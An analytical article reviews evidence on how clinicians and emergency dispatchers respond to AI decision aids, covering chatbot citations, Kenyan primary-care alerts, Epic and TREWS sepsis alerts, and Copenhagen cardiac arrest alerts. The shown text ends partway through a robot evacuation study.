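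*AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though some of the explanations contained errors. In another experiment, biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. These results suggest that explanations are a poor safeguard, but they don't isolate the effect of fluent language.

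The closest evidence concerns citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw a chatbot's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what they did when following the chatbot could change the outcome.

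| | At least one source seemed to support the chatbot | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, chatbot right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, chatbot wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, the physicians adopted 64% of the correct answers that contradicted their own and 35% of the incorrect ones. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, unlike the participants in the ear study, who switched to the advised answer about half the time whether it was right or wrong. The sources helped the physicians do this. When most of those rating a question saw support in at least one source, the chatbot was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when most did not.

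But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the most plausible ones, which physicians would have found hard to reject even without citations. Still, the result is a reason to worry about any signal that marks a flawed suggestion as reliable, because physicians may follow a usually reliable cue in the few cases where it is wrong.

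### Routine care in Kenya

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already chosen the relevant facts, and physicians cannot question or examine a patient. They also know that their answers cannot hurt anyone.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied what happened to real patients. Their 2025 trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. It analysed the patient's record as the officer filled it in, without being asked, and showed a green,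 yellow or red light. A red light meant a critical concern about what the officer had entered, whereas in the Pakistani trial it meant that the AI's own suggestion was doubtful.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

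An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Yet officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This looks like widespread under-reliance, whereas the planted errors in Pakistan revealed over-reliance.

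The two results are compatible. The Pakistani physicians had volunteered to spend 75 minutes on six cases and had a suggestion ready for each. The Kenyan officers received unrequested criticism during consultations lasting a median of 11 minutes, and acting on it could mean reconsidering a decision they had already made. Appropriate advice may also be impractical if the patient cannot afford a test or has already left. The trial did not establish why the officers held back from acting on the advice.

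Experts rated the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when they had AI Consult. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings are weaker evidence of better care than they seem. Similar caution applies to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits at Penda's clinics, which found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda, and OpenAI published the findings jointly with the company. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to more complete records.

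Research assistants in the later trial had to phone patients 3 and 14 days after their visits to find out which treatments had failed. Penda audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, but a clinician who rejects a correct suggestion may never learn that the patient got worse and went to another clinic.

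## Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Sepsis alerts, like the red lights in the Kenyan clinics, reach clinicians who have not asked for advice. The software scores every patient in a hospital, day and night, for sepsis, which most of them will never develop.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) puts related deaths in 2021 at about 21.4 million, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and they need to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because signs such as a fast pulse or sudden confusion have many other possible causes. Blood cultures, which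 test for bacteria in the blood, are slow and miss many cases.

Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, describes how one American hospital's alerts work. Every 15 minutes, the software reads each patient's electronic record and calculates a risk score. A score of at least 6% in the emergency department, or 8% on a ward, triggers a pop-up. The clinician can open a set of standard sepsis orders, or reply that the symptoms don't fit, that the patient needs further assessment or that treatment has already begun.

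### The Epic Sepsis Model

That hospital's software comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's figures.

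| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The absence of an alert was also weak evidence against sepsis, since one in 18 patients without an alert had it, compared with about one in 15 patients overall.

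Epic had reported much better results. Researchers often measure such models by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, which is 50% for a model that guesses. Epic reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan researchers found 63%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a later evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a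 blood culture.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false positives. But it would also miss more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version did better than the first at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations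 were still using the old version.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is at a site. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, and 20% of all the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, it flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, yet 26% of all the patients it flagged had sepsis. That share was higher in Oregon because sepsis was about three and a half times as common there.

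These percentages count each patient once, at the first high score. But the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a nurse may have to deal with many high scores for one patient. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

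### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It puts an icon next to the patient's name instead of interrupting with a pop-up. A clinician who opens it sees why the system raised the alert and enters whether the patient has sepsis.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) summarises two years of records from five hospitals. The sepsis alert system TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, or about 7%, and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to them.

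Clinicians who responded to an alert did not always agree with it, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. How often they were wrong can be estimated roughly from the records. They rejected 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who, in hindsight, met the researchers' criteria for sepsis, and confirmed about 25% of those for other patients. They were therefore nearly three times as likely to confirm a true alert as a false one.

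Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) then examined whether patients were more likely to survive when clinicians responded quickly to alerts. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), they analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

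*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons could themselves affect survival. The hospitals' records show that they more often dismissed alerts that came in the evening or at night, and alerts for patients with sepsis who lacked its typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Such patients might have died more often even if every alert had been confirmed at once. Staff who are slow to answer alerts may also be slow to provide other care. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only as far as the records capture them. The study's researchers also developed TREWS, and some have a financial interest in it.

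### How false alarms change the response

Laboratory experiments examined the effect of false alarms long before hospitals had sepsis alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them.

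Answering only some alerts is understandable, but it is usually a poor policy. A clinician who answers 12% of alerts at random will catch about 12% of the true ones. When alerts are similar, either all of them are worth checking or none are. Answering only some makes sense when the clinician can tell which are more likely to be true, for example from what she already knows about the patient.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared an aid that gave false alarms with one that missed events. They distinguished between acting when an alarm sounds and getting on with other work while it is silent. The aid that missed events mainly made participants less willing to trust its silence. The aid that gave false alarms also had this effect, but it made participants slower to act on its alarms as well and harmed their overall performance more. This suggests that false alarms are the more damaging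 fault, at least in a simulator where both kinds of error had only minor consequences for the participants.

Hospital figures fit this pattern only loosely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. That is close to the 12% of alerts that were correct in Michigan, but the figures come from different hospitals, and staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. At the hospital described in CAP Today, staff responded to about 50% to 60% of alerts within half an hour. Accuracy is therefore not the only influence on how people respond.

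The TREWS records contain more direct evidence of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. The number of recent admissions made no clear difference, so how busy the unit was does not obviously explain this. However, clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were more likely to answer the next one, so frequent alerts may make a unit less responsive even though some experience with the system helps individual clinicians.

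### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Even when only 12% of alerts are true, checking all of them is worthwhile if a missed case does more than about seven times the harm of a needless check and each true alert tells the clinician something new. In Michigan, true alerts usually did not. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 did not get timely antibiotics from their clinicians, or one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. If a check took five minutes, staff would spend more than three hours on checks for each patient whose treatment an alert could have sped up, even if they checked only the first alert for each patient. That time may be justified if it saves a life, but nurses would have to take it from other patients who are also ill.

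Staff who gave the first Epic model's alerts little weight were not showing algorithm aversion, because the alerts added little to their own judgement. Dismissing a TREWS alert without looking at the patient is harder to defend, because about a quarter of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis by the researchers' criteria, and many of those had not yet been prescribed antibiotics. The 29% of true alerts that clinicians rejected after an evaluation are more likely to reflect under-reliance, but some of those patients may not have had recognisable sepsis at the time.

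### What made clinicians willing to act

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital. Few of them understood how it worked. Some believed, wrongly, that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. This did not discourage them from using it, and they did not think that knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

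They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it performed with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads also helped, as did published evaluations and the chance to question the developers and adjust the alerts. They all preferred it to the old system, which one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder a blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

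Clinicians also wanted to check an alert by looking at the patient. At their request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it also shortened the warning time that makes prediction valuable. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

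The clinicians interviewed all worked at one hospital where the system was popular, and they described what they thought had influenced them. Some worried about the opposite mistake, that colleagues would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients, and a high response rate cannot show whether that had happened.

### Randomised trials

ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial of sepsis alerts in one emergency department. To test whether the alerts helped, the trial showed them to staff for only some patients, though the software recorded them for all. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives the results for 598 patients with sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more days alive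 and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 out of 28 compared with 22.5.

The trial used Epic's first model, so even an inaccurate aid can speed up care. But the system also notified a pharmacist, who may have produced part of the effect. The analysis also covered only patients with sepsis, so it leaves out the time staff spent on everyone else. The same review reports that alerts from an AI model in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

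SCREEN, a much larger Saudi trial, is the best evidence that alerts can save lives. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that Arabi and colleagues studied about 60,000 patients on 45 wards, which began using alerts in random order, five at a time. The alerts followed a simple rule that required two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state). After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. Patients with an alert were also more likely to get intravenous fluids and a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis.

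According to NEJM Clinician, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it, and ward staff received training. The trial cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effect of these arrangements. The trial also ran from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. More wards had alerts in the later months, so the result depends on how well the analysis allowed for changes over time.

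A more accurate alert may not improve patient outcomes. Giannini and colleagues (2019) evaluated an AI alert with a positive predictive value of 29%, higher than that of either Epic model. The alert led to slightly more lactate tests and fluids but did not significantly change mortality. It caught only 26% of cases, which limited how many patients it could help.

### Treatment and the missing answer

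Clinicians usually have time to check a sepsis alert. Among the cases that Epic's second model detected, the median time between the alert and the patient meeting the criteria for sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems. That is enough time to examine a patient and order tests, though the earliest alerts may come before the patient has visible signs.

Clinicians often can't tell afterwards whether a sepsis alert was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the treatment may have stopped sepsis, or the patient may have had a milder infection or none at all. A negative blood culture does not rule out sepsis, because cultures miss many cases. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a randomised trial of messages to clinicians treating suspected sepsis, found that many patients had negative cultures or stopped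 antibiotics early. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and make some infections more likely.

Clinicians get the clearest feedback when they dismiss an alert and the patient then becomes seriously ill. If they act on every alert, they may never find out how many were false.

Researchers also have difficulty judging whether an alert was correct. The criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 count a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts those steps, they can help make the alert look correct. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the criteria and a useful alert looks false. The criteria also miss patients with sepsis who were never treated. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched to the new model, which is somewhat reassuring.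 But these hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts, so the comparison cannot show how either model's alerts affected diagnosis. Running both models without showing clinicians the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

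## Cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

An emergency dispatcher who receives a cardiac arrest alert has seconds to respond and knows only what the caller says, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient and usually has hours to do it. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, estimate that the chance of survival falls by about 10% with every minute without resuscitation and is close to zero after 15 minutes. The dispatcher therefore has to recognise the arrest and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing on the patient's chest to keep the blood moving, until an ambulance arrives.

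Copenhagen's dispatchers get little practice at recognising cardiac arrest. There are about 65 of them, all nurses or paramedics, and each handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year. Callers can also mislead them, because many patients keep gasping after the heart stops and callers often mistake this for normal breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* and found that the obstacle researchers reported most often was difficulty judging the patient's breathing, particularly this gasping.

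### How the system works

The Danish company Corti built a decision aid for this problem. One program transcribes the call, and another uses the transcript to estimate, every second, how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. If the estimate passes a threshold, the warning "Suspect cardiac arrest" appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The warning does not show how confident the model is or which words triggered it. The model does not use background noise. An earlier version did, but passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like gasping and caused false alarms.

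The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that the system could spot 95% of arrests, compared with about 73% for Copenhagen's dispatchers. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues reported the first full test in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019). They ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. It recognised 84% of the arrests, compared with 72% for the dispatchers who took the calls.

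| | Model recognised it | Model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised it | 655 | 10 | 665 |
| Dispatcher missed it | 117 | 136 | 253 |
| Total | 772 | 146 | 918 |

The model was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against the dispatchers' 54. If dispatchers had seen the alerts and acted on all of them, they would have recognised about 85% of the arrests. But the model was tested on recordings, so the study couldn't measure how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

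### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of the total, because the servers lacked the capacity for the rest. When the model flagged a possible arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Of the 5,242 randomised calls, 4,283 turned out not to be arrests. The researchers excluded another 305 for reasons such as an earlier call about the same incident, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

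Dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They were free to ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician immediately.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
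| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The researchers dated their protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2019), eleven months after the trial began. The outcome they reported did not favor their product, so there is less reason to suspect, as people usually do when a protocol is late, that they chose it for its result.

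### A target the trial could not reach

Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

The figure of 10 points came from the 2014 recordings and was roughly the gap between the model's and the dispatchers' recognition rates across all arrests. The trial covered only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers do better on those, presumably because callers describe them more clearly. In the recordings, dispatchers recognised 655 (85%) of the 772 arrests that the model caught. The researchers could have seen from their own data that there was less room for improvement than the gap suggested.

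Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial missed 9.5% of cardiac arrests when the alert was hidden and 6.9% when they saw it, a reduction of about a quarter. A simple calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points for the reduction. The results are therefore compatible with an alert that does nothing, one that prevents a quarter of missed arrests, or even one that prevents more than half. If the true reduction is about a quarter, a trial would need roughly 1,700 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

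The same dispatchers also took calls in both groups, so seeing some alerts may have taught them to listen for signs of an arrest in every call. The trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2020) reproduces, includes among its questions whether any improvement would come from the alerts or from dispatchers' closer attention to cardiac arrest once the system arrived. Without a group of dispatchers who never saw an alert, the trial could not separate the two. Closer attention may matter a good deal. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Danish study in which recognition rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers learned to follow their existing question protocol strictly in every call. That study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes could have contributed.

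The timing is better evidence that the alerts changed little. They appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, yet dispatchers who saw them recognised it no faster. The published averages are precise enough to make an average gain of more than about 15 seconds unlikely. Dispatchers may have lost some of the 20 seconds by asking the two questions again, as instructed.

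### Did dispatchers refuse to comply?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, go further and write that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Two of the trial's researchers contributed to that paper.

The published results do not support "rarely". The researchers recorded whether dispatchers heeded or ignored each alert, but they do not report the totals. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert and missed 22. Judging by the group without alerts, they would otherwise have missed about 30. The best estimate is therefore that alerts led dispatchers to recognise about eight of the 30 arrests they would have missed. This suggests under-reliance, but the true number could plausibly be anything from none to more than 20.

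A missed arrest also does not prove that the dispatcher ignored the alert. She may have asked the caller again and received the same misleading answer. A caller in another room cannot tell whether the patient is breathing, and in the 2014 recordings, a third of callers were not beside the patient in the cases that only the model recognised, compared with 17% in the cases that dispatchers recognised.

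Blomberg and colleagues also write that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded the model. That total includes 22 arrests missed when dispatchers were shown an alert and 32 missed when the alert was hidden, so dispatchers could have heeded the model in only 22 of those calls.

### How many alerts were false

The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls that were not about a cardiac arrest, but there were 167,939 such calls and only 1,110 arrests. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, it produced about 940 true alerts and 4,370 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore 940 / (940 + 4,370), or about 18%. By the same calculation, the dispatchers were more selective.

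| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | about 940 | about 860 |
| Arrests missed | about 170 | about 250 |
| False alarms | about 4,370 | about 680 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The dispatchers missed more arrests than the model but raised less than a sixth as many false alarms, so a dispatcher was right to consider her own suspicion of an arrest more credible than the model's alerts.

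The model gave no alert for about 170 arrests. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a later analysis of these calls, in which the caller had described a different condition (31%), reported normal breathing (28%) or struggled with the language (23%). Such calls are hard for dispatchers too, and the lack of an alert might make a doubtful dispatcher more confident that nothing is wrong. The trial included only calls with an alert, so it could not detect such omission errors.

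### Was it a mistake to ignore an alert?

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have caught the 54 missed arrests but sent 1,519 extra full emergency responses. That is 28 extra responses for each additional arrest caught, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances driving with lights and sirens. The increase is modest because nearly two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls received a full response anyway, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill for other reasons.

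Not all of those 54 people would have lived. Zicari and colleagues put overall survival from cardiac arrest outside hospital at generally below 10%. If recognition during the call raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, full compliance would have saved about three lives in 16 months, with more than 500 extra responses for each life saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who else is waiting for those ambulances and physicians, which the trial did not measure. CPR also carries some risk for a person whose heart is beating, although such a patient would probably react before it did much harm. The researchers had made the model sensitive because they considered a missed arrest far worse than a false alarm.

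Asking two questions again takes far fewer resources than sending an ambulance. In the group with hidden alerts, 32 of the 2,661 flagged calls, or one in 83, were arrests that the dispatcher missed. If the questions take 15 seconds, dispatchers would spend about 20 minutes on them for each arrest they would otherwise miss. For the first Epic sepsis model, the equivalent was more than three hours. So it was reasonable for dispatchers not to send a full response on an alert alone, but it was nearly always worth repeating the two questions. A dispatcher who asked them and then rejected the alert was using the system as intended, even if the patient turned out to be in cardiac arrest.

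Amann and colleagues suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. Sweden already automates the sending of ambulances for most of its highest-priority cases once a dispatcher has assessed the call, according to EENA's *From manual routines to life-saving automation*. But the greatest benefit of early recognition is CPR, and someone still has to guide the caller through it. In the trial, alerts could not help with the 186 arrests that dispatchers recognised without beginning CPR instructions, more than three times the number they failed to recognise.

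### Why the alerts carried little weight

Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers might have disregarded alerts because of the number of false alarms, because the alerts came without any explanation, and because dispatchers remain responsible, and probably legally liable, for the decision. These ideas came from workshops between the trial's researchers and outside experts, so they are hypotheses rather than dispatchers' own accounts. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), researchers instead observed dispatchers at work in a critical care hub to find out where AI might help them, if anywhere.

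Alert fatigue from the volume of alerts is an unlikely explanation. Dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts in 16 months, about 40 each, or two or three a month. A nurse on a ward with sepsis alerts may see that many in a shift.

It is more likely that dispatchers had too little experience with the system to learn when it was useful. They had a one-hour training session and a month's pilot before the trial. The average dispatcher then saw 40 alerts, of which about seven were true, and most of those were for arrests she would have recognised anyway. Only about 30 alerts in the whole trial were for arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed, so more than half of the 65 dispatchers cannot have received one. The clinicians who used TREWS, by contrast, came to trust it by watching it work.

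Explanations might help, for example by highlighting the words that triggered the alert. Amann and colleagues argue that without explanations, a dispatcher has no basis for deciding whether to follow the system. However, she can still question the caller. Highlighted words could remind her of something she had dismissed earlier in the call, but she would have to read them while talking to someone in a panic.

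### Swedish dispatchers who wanted the advice

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results appeared. Research on such alerts has grown slowly since. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

A Swedish trial of a different dispatch problem shows that dispatchers are not generally reluctant to use AI. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. In a random half of these situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model was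 confident and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

Dispatchers chose the patient the model favoured 54.0% of the time when the advice was hidden and 80.9% of the time when they could see it. This implies that the advice changed nearly 60% of the decisions in which they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Some dispatchers seem to have repeated the comparison when the advice was hidden, hoping to see it the second time.

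The researchers judged the decisions by a standard score that ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Across 1,245 situations, the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst score 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have done so 55.7% of the time. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result statistically insignificant. They also stopped recruiting early so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis.

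If dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. They overruled it in about 126 situations, which lost them about 26 more correct decisions than it gained. Their choice of when to follow it looks close to arbitrary. If they had accepted a random 60% of the advice that contradicted them, they would have been right about 68% of the time, which matches their actual accuracy.

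The colours made little difference to whether the Swedish dispatchers followed a recommendation. They followed 81.7% of the confident recommendations and 80.3% of the others, although the confident ones were right 78.5% of the time and the others only 67.4%. Amann and colleagues had given the lack of a confidence rating as one reason why dispatchers in Copenhagen could not judge the alerts, but the Swedish dispatchers had a rating and made no visible use of it.

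Both trials took place in Scandinavian dispatch centres with medically trained staff, yet dispatchers in Sweden mostly followed the AI and those in Copenhagen apparently did not. The conditions, rather than the domain, can explain this difference. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice, and it was right far more often than wrong. They had to send the ambulance to somebody, so accepting the advice used no extra resources. They could also take a minute or two to discuss it, because their patients had low priority and typically waited about 45 minutes. In Copenhagen, the advice interrupted an urgent call and was usually wrong, and accepting it committed an ambulance and a physician.

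### What dispatchers find out afterwards

A dispatcher who acts on a false alert soon learns that it was false. She is supposed to stay on the line, and either the patient reacts to the chest compressions or the ambulance crew arrives and finds that the heart is beating. If she wrongly dismisses a true alert, she has no reason to stay on the line. In the 2014 recordings, 96% of the calls about arrests that only the model recognised ended before the ambulance arrived, compared with 73% of those about arrests that dispatchers recognised. The researchers identified the missed arrests by matching calls to a national registry. Unless someone tells the dispatcher about the arrests she missed, she will see only the model's false alarms and will come to think the model less useful than it is.

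## People following a guide robot out of a smoke-filled building

Each dispatcher in Copenhagen could judge the system from a training session and about 40 alerts, but someone leaving a burning building may have to decide whether to trust a decision aid the first time they see it. The best-studied example is an experimental robot that points people to an exit.

People tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, even when another exit is nearer, and crowds can then block that door. Alan Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A robot that directed some of the crowd to another exit could save lives if its directions were right and people followed them.

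### Forty-two volunteers and a smoke alarm

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Wagner and three colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a guide robot out of a smoke-filled building. They paid 42 volunteers, most of them students, $10 each and did not tell them there would be an emergency.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which either went straight to the room or first entered the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the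 door to find the robot lit up in red, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in by, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

The main experiment had 26 participants, and all of them followed the robot. The researchers then tried less trustworthy robots on three smaller groups.

| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Stayed beside it | Took the marked exit |
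|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Went to the wrong room and circled | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down before the emergency | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Became immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room in the emergency | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

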